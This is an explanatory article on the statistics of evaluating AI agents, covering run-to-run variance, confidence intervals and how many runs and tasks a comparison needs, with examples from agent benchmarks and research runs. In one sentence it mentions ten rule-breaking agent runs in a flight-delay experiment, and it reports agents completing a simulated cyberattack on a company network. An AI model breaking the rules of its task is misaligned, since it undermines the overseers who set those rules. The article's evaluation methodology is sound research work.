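ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between the agent's mean scores on different tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between its runs on the same task. Suppose an agent scores 50 percent on a benchmark. If it always solves the same half of the tasks and never the other half, the ICC is 1, and repeating a run gives the same result. If it solves every task half the time, the ICC is 0, and all the variation is between runs of the same task.

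*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two sets of questions that agents answer with tools such as web search. GAIA has about 160 questions at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES requires an agent to find and combine facts from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times, with a two-minute limit per attempt. A second language model judged the answers, and timeouts counted as wrong, so the variation between runs includes any inconsistency in the judging and any technical failures.

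The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. Mustahsan and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good. GPT-4o with web search had the lowest ICC, on GAIA's hardest level, where about 70 percent of the variance came from differences between repeated attempts at the same question. For DeepSWE-preview on SWE-Bench-Verified, the ICC is roughly 0.5, estimated from its mean and standard deviation in R2E-Gym (own calculation).

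An agent with a higher ICC can still vary more from run to run, although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a higher ICC as a sign of consistency. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5 answered 44.2 percent of the questions correctly and had an ICC of 0.629, while GPT-4o answered 6.6 percent correctly and had an ICC about half as high. For results that are either right or wrong, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. Multiplying this by 1 − ICC gives the variance between runs. The corresponding standard deviation per question is about 21 points for GPT-4o and 30 points for GPT-5 (own calculation), so GPT-5's results varied more between runs despite its higher ICC. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, which left little variation of any kind.

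An ICC therefore describes an agent on a particular set of tasks and doesn't carry over to a different benchmark. Estimating it also takes many runs. Mustahsan and colleagues found that the value settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on structured tasks and after at least 32 on complex reasoning. TasteVal has six runs per model on each task, which is fewer than either kind of task required.

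### How well is the spread itself known?

A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is very uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.84 to 1.24 times the measured value with 52 runs, 0.69 to 1.83 times with ten, and 0.52 to 6.3 times with three (own calculation). For a standard deviation of 2 points measured from three runs, that interval is about 1 to 13 points.

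The spreads in the table are standard deviations. Points are on a scale of 0 to 100, and the number of runs is per agent and setting.

| Task | Length of one run | Runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer operation, average of 50 tasks (*cua-speedrun*) | about 90 seconds per task | 5 | 1.8 points |
| One question from GAIA's hardest level (Mustahsan and colleagues) | at most 2 minutes | 64 | 21 to 30 points (own calculation) |
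| SWE-Bench-Verified, average of 500 problems (Bjarnason and colleagues) | about 31 tool calls per problem (own calculation) | 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 points |
| One problem from SWE-Bench-Verified (Bjarnason and colleagues) | about 31 tool calls (own calculation) | 10 | 16 to 40 points (own calculation) |
| Flight-delay program (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka) | at most about 2.5 hours on average (own calculation) | 52 | 0.0107 AUC, about two fifths of the average gain |
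| Selecting post-training data, score in one subject (Wang and colleagues) | five rounds of about 30 minutes, plus training | 3 seeds, possibly of the training only | mostly 1 to 3 points, at most 6.9 |
| One office task, selected cases (Shi and colleagues) | usually more than 100 steps | 3 | 0 to 38 points (own calculation) |

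## What can one or two very long runs establish?

When a research project lasts days or weeks, evaluators usually run it only once or twice, so they can't measure how much its results vary. They still use those runs to claim that an agent can do something, that it does so with a certain frequency, or that it does so more often than another agent. A single run can establish only the first of these claims.

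### What an agent can do

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that researchers need large samples to measure average performance, but not to find out what an agent can achieve under favourable conditions. They had Claude Opus 4.6, running in the OpenClaw scaffold, build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. People intervened four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent couldn't find credentials it had already received. This one run proves that an agent can publish an app with that amount of help, and later failures would not change that.

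A single success at research can be just as conclusive. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five tasks from machine-learning papers that leading conferences had highlighted in 2025. They kept each paper's data, scoring programs and baselines (the older methods that the new one was meant to beat), but removed the paper's own method. GPT-5, in a scaffold the researchers built, had 12 hours and $10 of model use to invent a method that beat the best baseline. It succeeded in one of fifteen runs, three on each task.

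The task in that run was to explain which parts of a time series drive a model's prediction. The agent's method scored 0.589 on one of the two main measures, compared with 0.463 for the published method, but 0.525 on the other, compared with 0.602. On average it was 7 percent ahead. GPT-5 can therefore match expert work on at least one such problem, by that problem's own scoring.

A failed run is much less conclusive. An agent that succeeds in 10 percent of its runs will usually fail on a single attempt, and has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row (own calculation).

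Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reported two failures of this kind. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in tabular data that worsen a model's predictions. For each question, the agent had six days, GPU time and $3,000 of model use to produce a conference paper.

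The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would. On a six-point scale, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the tabular paper a 1, both clear rejections. The agent had handled the engineering well, but the reviewers criticized its choice of data and found that its conclusions went beyond the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues call this early evidence that today's frontier models cannot answer open-ended research questions that take weeks. Two failures show that the agent can fail badly at such questions, but not that it cannot succeed.

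### How often it happens

An exact binomial interval gives the success rates compatible with an observed count. It excludes a rate if that rate would produce a count at least as high, or at least as low, less than 2.5 percent of the time. After one success in one run, the interval therefore excludes only rates below 2.5 percent.

When every run fails, only the upper limit on the success rate matters, and analysts usually put the whole 5 percent error probability on that side. An agent with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n once n reaches about ten. The table gives one-sided 95 percent limits where there were no successes and two-sided 95 percent intervals elsewhere (own calculations).

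| Result | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 2.5 to 100 percent |
| 0 successes in 1 run | up to 95 percent |
| 0 successes in 2 runs | up to 78 percent |
| 0 successes in 10 runs | up to 26 percent |
| 1 success in 15 runs | 0.2 to 32 percent |
| 3 successes in 10 runs | 7 to 65 percent |
| 6 successes in 10 runs | 26 to 88 percent |

By this count, the two rejections are compatible with an agent that writes an acceptable paper three times out of four. They also provide little evidence about the accuracy of the forecasts that Kirgis and colleagues collected before the runs. Twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30 percent that the agent's work would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance independently, both would fail 49 percent of the time (own calculation).

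Counting only acceptances ignores the information in the grades, though. An agent whose papers usually came close to acceptance would be unlikely to receive a 1 and a 2, unless the quality of its work varied widely between runs. The grades therefore make a high success rate less plausible than the binomial limit suggests. How much less plausible depends on how much such grades vary from run to run, which can't be estimated from two runs on different questions.

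ResearchGym supports a firmer statement about frequency. One success in fifteen runs puts the upper limit on the success rate at 32 percent, so Garikaparthi and colleagues have good grounds for calling the agent unreliable on the five tasks as a group. But the interval is calculated as if every run had the same chance of success, and the tasks may well differ. On the time-series task alone, one success in three runs is compatible with any rate from about 1 to 91 percent. On each of the other four tasks, three failures in three runs are compatible with rates up to 63 percent (own calculations).

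An evaluator who had done only one of these runs per task might have seen the agent beat a published method, or seen no success at all. On a reinforcement-learning task where the best baseline scored 3,395, the agent averaged 580 with a standard deviation of 585, and its best run reached 1,407. In three of the fifteen runs, the agent produced no valid result on the main part of the task.

### Whether one agent does it more often

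Comparing two success rates is harder still, because both are uncertain. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. A newer checkpoint, or saved version of the model, completed it in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

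The two versions could be equally good even though the success rate doubled from three in ten attempts to six in ten. If they were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37, own calculation). The newer version would have needed nine successes against the older version's three to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

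With fewer runs, even a perfect split between two agents may not be statistically significant. If one agent fails all three of its runs and the other succeeds in all three, p is 0.10. Each agent needs at least four runs for such a split to give p below 0.05 (own calculation). With one run each, a success and a failure give p = 1. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limit and write that open-world evaluations "cannot cleanly rank models", because runs with the same setup may differ more than the agents do.

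Garikaparthi and colleagues nevertheless compare two other agents using one reported score per task. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62 of the published method's score, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24. The gap arose mainly because Claude Code delivered no valid result on three of the five tasks. If these agents varied between runs as much as GPT-5 did, the gap of 0.38 would have a standard error of about 0.23 (own calculation), so chance could account for it.

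Kirgis and colleagues also gave the tabular question to a second agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the first result. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no novel contribution, so a fault specific to OpenClaw is a less likely explanation. But both the model and the scaffold were different, so the run doesn't show what Claude Opus 4.8 would have done on a second attempt.

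### What a detailed log adds

The best argument for studying a single long run closely is that its log can show how a failure came about. In the tabular run, Claude Opus 4.8 considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It had about 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it argued that no detector of the required kind could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. In the personas run, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

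These details are direct evidence of prioritization quality. The original authors found the agent's early ideas reasonable and similar to their own, so the trouble began when it had to decide which ideas to drop and what to try next. The agent also had warnings from its own reviewer, a second agent that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. The agent responded mostly by adding caveats. A score of 1 out of 6 would not have shown where the agent went wrong or how it handled the reviews.

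A log can also show whether a run failed because of a bad idea or a botched implementation. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a short description of the published method's central idea and had it try the tasks again. On the reinforcement-learning task, its plan showed that it had understood the idea, but the program meant to generate extra training data never produced any, so that run almost certainly failed in execution.

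Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude from the runs with hints that execution held the agent back more than ideas did. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with sound engineering but poor research judgement. Both can be right about their own runs, since the models, tasks and budgets differed, but we can't tell from either set of logs which weakness would dominate in another project.

Even with a complete log, a run can be explained in different ways. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analysed one run on the tabular question with software that labels each step of an agent's work. The software labelled only two of 580 outputs from the lead agent as forming hypotheses. The agents used about 22,000 tokens to devise solutions and 7.8 million to review their own manuscript.

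The lead agent may have tended to choose routine work, or the scaffold may have given it too little support for scientific work. Some of its reasoning may also be missing from the log. The labels are uncertain because a language model assigned them and had to choose one main activity for each output. Pilditch and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and write that firmer claims would need repeated runs on several tasks.

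### From one log to the next run

In the longest of these cases, described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent spent ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. In that single run, it tested about 100 hypotheses, one at a time, using some 2,400 hours of processor time. People set the research question, decided when to move to a new phase and occasionally redirected the work, but the agent chose the individual experiments.

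On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy rose from 69.7 to 96.6 percent. The first change the agent kept accounted for about 80 percent of that gain. The agent kept nine of its first 13 changes but only six of the next 29. In the later phases, it built every proposal on the current best design and never returned to an abandoned design, even when progress stalled.

A habit that recurs over dozens of decisions in one run is good evidence of how the agent behaved in that run. The cause of the habit is less certain, because the researchers' rules required the agent to keep a change if it improved the score and discard it otherwise. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to this rule, but they had no run under a different rule for comparison. The brief also suggested repeating experiments with several seeds, but the agent never proposed this on its own. Some of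 the smaller improvements it kept, such as one of 0.12 percentage points, may therefore have been noise.

The 100 hypotheses are not 100 independent observations of the agent, since each depended on what had come before. The sample size for estimating what share of runs would show the same habit is one, and the result is again compatible with any share from 2.5 to 100 percent. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that the run-to-run variance is unknown and that another run could easily end with a different design. They predict that the general pattern (rapid gains, stagnation, then recovery after the agent receives new tools) will recur on similar problems, a prediction other researchers could test.

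Kirgis and colleagues have somewhat more evidence, because they report consistent failure modes across five runs: two pilots, the two main runs and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. If five comparable runs all showed the same failure, the lower end of the exact interval for its true frequency would be 48 percent (own calculation). But these runs used different settings, questions and models, and some of the failure categories are broad. Claude Opus 4.8 left more than half of its model budget unspent in both main runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol used up the same budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Kirgis and colleagues count both as poor resource management, but someone predicting the next run would need to know which to expect.

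## How many runs does it take to tell two agents apart?

The number of runs needed depends on how large the gap between the agents is relative to their run-to-run standard deviation. If the gap equals one standard deviation, an evaluator needs about 16 runs of each agent. If the gap is half as large, the evaluator needs four times as many, or about 64. These figures apply to one fixed task, or to a fixed benchmark whose average score counts as a single result. Conclusions about tasks outside the benchmark require a different calculation.

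### The sample-size rule

Suppose each agent makes n runs and both agents' scores have the same standard deviation, sd. The standard error of each agent's mean is sd/√n, and the standard error of the difference between the means is sd × √(2/n). If the evaluator reports a difference whenever the observed gap is larger than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, they will wrongly report a difference between two equally good agents 5 percent of the time.

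If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold half the time, so the power would be only 50 percent. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20 percent of the time. For 80 percent power, the true gap must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × sd × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

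n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × sd² / gap² ≈ 16 × sd² / gap²

Bjarnason and colleagues derive the formula this way, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the rounded version. For two agents with mean scores of 50 and 56 points and a standard deviation of 8, the rule gives about 28 runs each (own calculation). For 90 percent power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the constant rises from 16 to 21.

Miller gives a more general formula that counts questions instead of runs:

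number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / gap²

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between agents A and B varies from question to question, σ² is the random variance of one answer, and K is the number of answers each agent gives to every question. A single fixed task has only one question, so ω² is zero. If both agents also have the same variance and number of runs, solving for K gives the rule above.

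The rule also works in reverse to find the smallest gap that a given number of runs can detect. The table shows this minimum detectable difference in units of the run-to-run standard deviation (own calculations).

| Runs per arm | Spread known in advance | Spread estimated from the same runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.80 | 5.65 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 3.07 |
| 6 | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
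| 52 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The last column is realistic for most studies, because evaluators rarely know the standard deviation in advance. They estimate it from the runs they are comparing, so they must use Student's t distribution. With three runs per arm, this raises the significance threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.78. The estimated standard deviation can also be too high by chance, which can hide a real difference between the agents.

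The correction adds only about one run per arm to the number the rule gives (own calculation), so it matters when that number is three but hardly when it is a hundred. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) illustrates this with a slightly different design, which measures how much a series of scaffold revisions changes an agent's score. Detecting an average gain of 10 points takes 12 independent series by the normal formula and 14 by the corrected one. Detecting an average gain of 3 points takes 124 and 126.

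### What the flight experiment would have needed

In the flight experiment, the median standard deviation for agents using GLM-5.3 Flash was 0.0104 AUC, and switching to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091. According to the rule, detecting an improvement of that size takes 16 × 0.0104² / 0.0091², or about 21 runs with each model.

Differences between scaffolds were smaller. The widest gap between two agents on GLM-5.3 was 0.0067, which takes 39 runs of each agent to detect. On GLM-5.3 Flash it was 0.0039, which takes 113. With the 52 runs of each agent that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made, the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.0039 was only about 50% (own calculation).

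Showing that an agent improved on the starting program takes far fewer runs than telling two agents apart. The starting program's score is fixed, so only the agent's score varies between runs, and the constant falls from 16 to 8. The average gain with GLM-5.3 Flash was also large, at 0.0232 AUC, or 2.2 standard deviations. Four runs are enough to detect it, even with the correction for small samples (own calculations).

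These counts depend on estimated gaps, which are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the gain from the larger model was 0.0066 to 0.0115, so the required number could be from 13 to 40 runs. For the gap of 0.0039, the interval extends to about zero, so 113 runs could be far too few (own calculations). The counts also depend on the data used for scoring. On the 2007 flights, the larger model's advantage shrank to 0.44 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 82 runs per arm.

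### How often the wrong agent wins

A team choosing an agent may care less about statistical significance than about the risk of picking the worse one. In the first round of the flight experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each of six agents three times on each of six models. For four of the models, the gap between the best and worst agents' averages was 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between the best and worst runs of a single agent. Six equally good agents would produce a ratio of about 0.9 by chance, so the averages for those four models gave little reason to prefer one agent to another.

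The 52 runs per agent in the second round were enough to measure the risk directly. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one agent with the average of every such set from another agent on the same model. The agent with the lower overall mean won 28 to 44 percent of these comparisons, depending on the pair, where chance alone would give 50 percent.

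The smaller model beat GLM-5.3 in 28 percent of single-run comparisons overall. The rate varied by scaffold, from 15 percent with pi, which gained the most from the larger model, to 33 percent with Hermes and 35 percent with OpenCode.

If scores are normally distributed and the true gap is d standard deviations, the probability that the worse agent has the higher average after n runs each is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds d × √(n/2). For the upgrade, where d is about 0.87, this gives 27 percent with one run each, close to the measured 28 percent. It falls to 14 percent with three runs and 5 percent with seven (own calculations). Picking the better agent 95 percent of the time therefore takes about a third as many runs as detecting the gap with 80 percent power. That smaller number is reasonable for a team that only has to choose an agent and would lose little by choosing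 wrongly, but it isn't enough for a researcher who wants to claim that one agent is better.

Small studies also exaggerate the gaps they detect. With three runs per arm and a known spread, an observed gap must exceed 1.6 standard deviations to be significant. For the upgrade, that threshold is about 0.0167 AUC, but the gap measured across all runs was 0.0091 (own calculation). Any three-run study that correctly reported a significant improvement would have overstated it by more than 80 percent.

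*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a comparison of two agent configurations on five tasks. After one run per task, one configuration led by 0.054 overall. The evaluator then ran both configurations three times on each task, and the lead fell to 0.0035. Most of the original gap came from a single task, on which the other configuration had scored unusually low and trailed by 0.300. In the repeated runs, both configurations scored 0.800 on that task every time.

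The remaining difference of 0.0035 was 2.41 standard errors from zero, which was not significant at the 5 percent level. The analysis had only five independent observations, one average difference per task, so the correct threshold was 2.78, from the t distribution, rather than the normal distribution's 1.96. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.0005 to 0.0074.

### The power table for SWE-Bench-Verified

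Bjarnason and colleagues apply the formula to whole passes through the 500 problems of SWE-Bench-Verified. They use the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from their experiments, which were 0.7, 1.5 and 1.8 percentage points. With the median value, detecting an improvement of 2 points takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. Detecting the 2-point improvement with 95 percent power takes 15 runs.

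The table gives their numbers for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. The numbers in brackets apply when the evaluator has to estimate the spread from the same runs (own calculations).

| True improvement | Spread of 0.7 points | Spread of 1.5 points | Spread of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 (9) | 36 (37) | 51 (52) |
| 2 points | 2 (4) | 9 (10) | 13 (14) |
| 5 points | 1 (2) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
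| 10 points | 1 (2) | 1 (2) | 1 (3) |

A single run can't show how much scores vary between runs, so single-run results can be interpreted only if the evaluator already knows the standard deviation from earlier work. If it is 1.5 points, two single-run scores must differ by at least 4.2 points for the difference to be significant (own calculation). A gap of 10 points would be well above this threshold, but many reported improvements are only 2 or 3 points and would not be significant.

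Using another agent's standard deviation is risky, however. The required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, so detecting a 1-point improvement takes 8 runs if the standard deviation is 0.7 points and 51 if it is 1.8. Measuring the agent's own standard deviation helps, but after ten runs the true value could still be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate. If the calculation gives 36 runs, the number actually needed could be anywhere from about 17 to about 118 (own calculation).

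The table also applies only to these 500 problems, because every run used the same ones. For DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, drawing a different 500 problems of the same kind would shift the average score by about 1.5 points (own calculation), as much as the variation between runs. Part of this shift would cancel out when comparing two agents on the same new problems, but more runs on the old ones would not reduce it.

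### Misleading estimates of the spread

A small pilot study often makes an agent look steadier than it is. If scores are normally distributed, three runs give a standard deviation less than half the true value 22 percent of the time (own calculation). An evaluator who put that estimate into the rule would plan for less than a quarter of the runs needed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats a recommendation by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) to make at least 20 pilot runs. Even with 20, the number of runs needed could be 0.58 to 2.1 times the calculated number (own calculation).

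The problem is worse when scores form two peaks. The hypothetical agent that scores around 70 or 40 points, depending on its first choice of direction, has a standard deviation of 15.8 points. Detecting a gap of 6 points therefore takes about 110 runs per arm. But if three pilot runs all happen to take the same direction, the estimated standard deviation drops to around 5 points, and the rule gives only about 11 runs per arm (own calculation).

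A score distribution with two peaks can also cause false alarms. Suppose two equally good agents of this kind make two runs each. One time in eight, both runs of one agent take the good direction and both runs of the other take the poor one. Each agent's runs then look consistent, so the t-test usually gives a significant result. This pushes the overall false-alarm rate above 10 percent, instead of the intended 5 (own calculation).

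A few extreme scores can enlarge the estimated spread and so increase the number of runs planned. Including the ten rule-breaking runs in the flight experiment raises the median standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, which would increase the number of runs needed to detect any given gap by about 55 percent (own calculation). Evaluators should therefore decide before the study what makes a run invalid, and report how many invalid runs each agent produced.

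Some evaluators avoid assuming that scores are normally distributed by using the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs many times and measures how much the result changes. But it cannot recover outcomes that never appeared in those runs. In experiments by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* summarizes, the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10 percent of the time with fewer than ten runs, twice the intended 5 percent. Welch's t-test, which allows the two agents to have different spreads, came closer to 5 percent but still exceeded it in small samples.

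### Pass-or-fail results

When a run can only pass or fail, an agent with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), and the sum of the two agents' variances replaces 2 × sd² in the rule. With this formula, showing that a 60 percent success rate is better than a 30 percent one takes about 40 runs per agent, though it takes close to 50 if the evaluator uses Fisher's exact test. For 60 percent against 50 percent, the formula gives about 385 runs per agent (own calculations).

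The normal approximation is also less reliable when each run is scored only as a pass or a failure. Miller relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of each one. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many evaluations have too few observations for this. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known success rates. In those with 100 observations, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

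The formula is much less reliable at the sample sizes common in agent research. If an agent fails all three of its runs, the formula estimates a variance of zero, so the 95 percent interval contains only 0 percent. If all true success rates from 0 to 100 percent are equally likely, intervals calculated from three runs contain the true rate only about half the time (own calculation).

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives that are almost as easy to calculate. The first is the Wilson interval, which contains the success rates compatible with the observed count, given the variance each rate would imply rather than the variance estimated from the sample. For three failures in three runs, it extends from 0 to 56 percent (own calculation). The second is a Bayesian interval, calculated by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updating on the results. The exact binomial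 interval is also safe, but tends to be wider than necessary.

This criticism applies less strongly to Bjarnason and colleagues' table, because each of their scores is already an average over 500 problems. An evaluator can also still use the normal formula for rough planning, to see whether a study needs 10 runs or 400, and then analyse the results with a method suited to small samples.

### Gaps chosen after seeing the data

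Before the study, the evaluator should set the gap in the formula to the smallest difference that would change a decision. A team might decide, for instance, that a new agent is worth its higher price only if it scores at least 3 points more. If the budget does not cover enough runs to detect a 3-point difference, the team knows in advance that a non-significant result will not settle whether the new agent is worth its price.

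Using the observed gap instead makes the study look better than it was. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka acknowledge this about their own run counts, writing that picking out the widest gaps after seeing the scores "flatters them". The widest of several observed gaps is likely to be wide partly by chance, so the number of runs calculated from it is likely to be too small.

The same objection applies to calculating a study's power after the fact from the gap it found. A result exactly at the significance threshold has a calculated power of about 50 percent, whatever the true gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls this reasoning circular because the calculation largely restates the p-value. When a study finds no significant difference, the minimum detectable difference is more informative because it depends on the spread and the number of runs, not on the observed gap.

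### Comparing many agents at once

Six agents form 15 pairs, and each comparison can produce a false alarm. If all six are equally good and the evaluator tests every pair at the 5 percent level, at least one pair will appear to differ about 37 percent of the time (own calculation). The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a single comparison in advance or by applying a stricter threshold to every comparison.

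The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested whether changing from GLM-5.3 Flash to DeepSeek 4.1 Flash helped some scaffolds more than others, using Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons. Hermes gained 0.0059 more than OpenCode, with a 95 percent interval from 0.0002 to 0.0116. This difference would have been just significant on its own, but its p-value was the second smallest of three, so Holm's method doubled the p-value to 0.095.

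Whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on how many comparisons the evaluator corrects for. On DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, pi led OpenCode by 0.0053, or 2.4 standard errors (p = 0.016). Multiplying the p-value by three, to correct for the three pairs of agents compared on that model, leaves it just below 0.05. Multiplying it by six, to include the pairs on the other model in the same experiment, raises it to about 0.10 (own calculations). An evaluator who chose the number of comparisons after seeing the scores could reach either conclusion.

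A stricter threshold also requires more runs. To keep 80 percent power for each pair under Bonferroni's correction, an evaluator needs about a third more runs per agent for three comparisons and about 80 percent more for fifteen (own calculation). The 113 runs needed to separate two agents on GLM-5.3 Flash become about 150 if the evaluator tests all three pairs. Running many agents a few times each is a poor way to find small differences.

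### An old problem in machine learning

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, met the same problem earlier. Henderson and colleagues (2018) showed that two groups of five runs of one algorithm could look like two different algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that researchers had cut the number of runs as benchmarks came to need more compute, and recommended reporting intervals and averages that are less affected by extreme scores. Practice in that field has since improved, at least where runs take little compute. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, made 20 runs of each method to find how many they needed. On average, the 95 percent interval was about ±90 percent of the mean with two runs, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five. They settled on ten runs.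 On two of the eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three happened to have similar scores. Evaluations of AI agents still use far fewer runs. MLE-bench specifies at least three seeds, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls three repeats a workable minimum, and some studies still run each setting once per task. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which concerns agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses, acknowledges that many studies cannot make enough runs to support strong claims. It recommends reporting the size of each difference alongside the significance test, and warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence that two agents are equal.

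## Is it better to add runs or to add tasks?

Adding tasks is usually better for a claim about research in general, because an agent's advantage varies from task to task and more runs on the same tasks can't average out that variation. Adding runs makes more sense when the claim concerns only the tasks already in the benchmark, or when a new task costs far more than a run.

### Two sources of uncertainty

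Suppose two agents each make R runs on the same T tasks, and the evaluator averages the gap between them over the tasks. Each task has a true gap, which unlimited runs would reveal. Let τ be the standard deviation of these true gaps across tasks, and σ the run-to-run standard deviation of each agent on a single task. The squared standard error of the average gap is

SE² = τ²/T + 2σ²/(TR)

This is the variance in Miller's sample-size formula, with tasks in place of questions. The τ²/T term comes from the choice of tasks and shrinks only if the evaluator adds tasks. The 2σ²/(TR) term comes from randomness in the runs, with a factor of 2 because both agents' runs vary. It depends on the total number of runs per agent, TR, regardless of how the evaluator divides them among tasks.

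Compute multipliers are ratios, so they are easier to analyze as natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. We assume τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.6 in these units. The ratio between the two agents on a typical task then differs from their average ratio by a factor of about 1.6, and a typical run differs from its agent's mean by a factor of about 1.8. With eight tasks and six runs, the squared standard error is 0.25/8 + 0.72/48, or 0.046, so the standard error is 0.215. The table compares this design with others (own calculations). Its last column leaves out τ, so it applies only to the tasks in the study.

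| Tasks | Runs per task | Runs per agent | Standard error, research in general | Standard error, these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 48 | 0.215 | 0.122 |
| 8 | 12 | 96 | 0.197 | 0.087 |
| 16 | 6 | 96 | 0.152 | 0.087 |
| 48 | 1 | 48 | 0.142 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 0.515 | 0.122 |
| 8 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.177 | 0 |

Doubling the runs per task and doubling the tasks both take 96 runs per agent, but doubling the tasks reduces the standard error more than three times as much. With eight tasks, the standard error cannot fall below 0.177, however many runs are added. Making one run on each of 48 tasks gives a smaller standard error than making 96 runs on 16 tasks.

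The one-task design resembles the flight experiment, in which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured σ well but could learn nothing about τ.

With only one run per task, an evaluator can calculate the total standard error from the spread of the observed gaps across tasks, but can't tell how much of it a second round of runs would remove. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points this out for benchmarks graded by language models.

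### Are the tasks a sample?

Researchers disagree about whether an error bar should include the variation between tasks (τ). *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) names both sources of variance but counts only the variation between runs, because the mix of task difficulty is the same in every experiment. Using the same tasks makes a comparison fair, but an agent may still lead on some tasks and trail on others, so its overall lead depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. An error bar that leaves out τ is therefore correct for a claim about those tasks but too narrow for a broader claim.

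*BountyBench* (2025), which tests agents on security flaws in real software, resamples both the software projects and the flaws. Its intervals therefore show the success rates to expect on a new benchmark drawn from the same source.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts considering only the variation between runs when the specific questions themselves matter, as in a driving test with published questions or an important open problem in mathematics. Wang argues that the questions in most benchmarks represent an underlying ability, so the variation between questions must count too. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52, and neither changes its answers between runs. Repeating the test would give the same two-question gap every time, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

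In the worked example, suppose the observed ratio between the agents is 1.4, or 0.34 in log units. The log ratio is 2.7 standard errors from zero if the claim is only about the eight tasks, but 1.6 if it is about research of that kind in general (own calculation). The data would then show that one agent is better on the eight tasks, but not that it is better at that kind of research.

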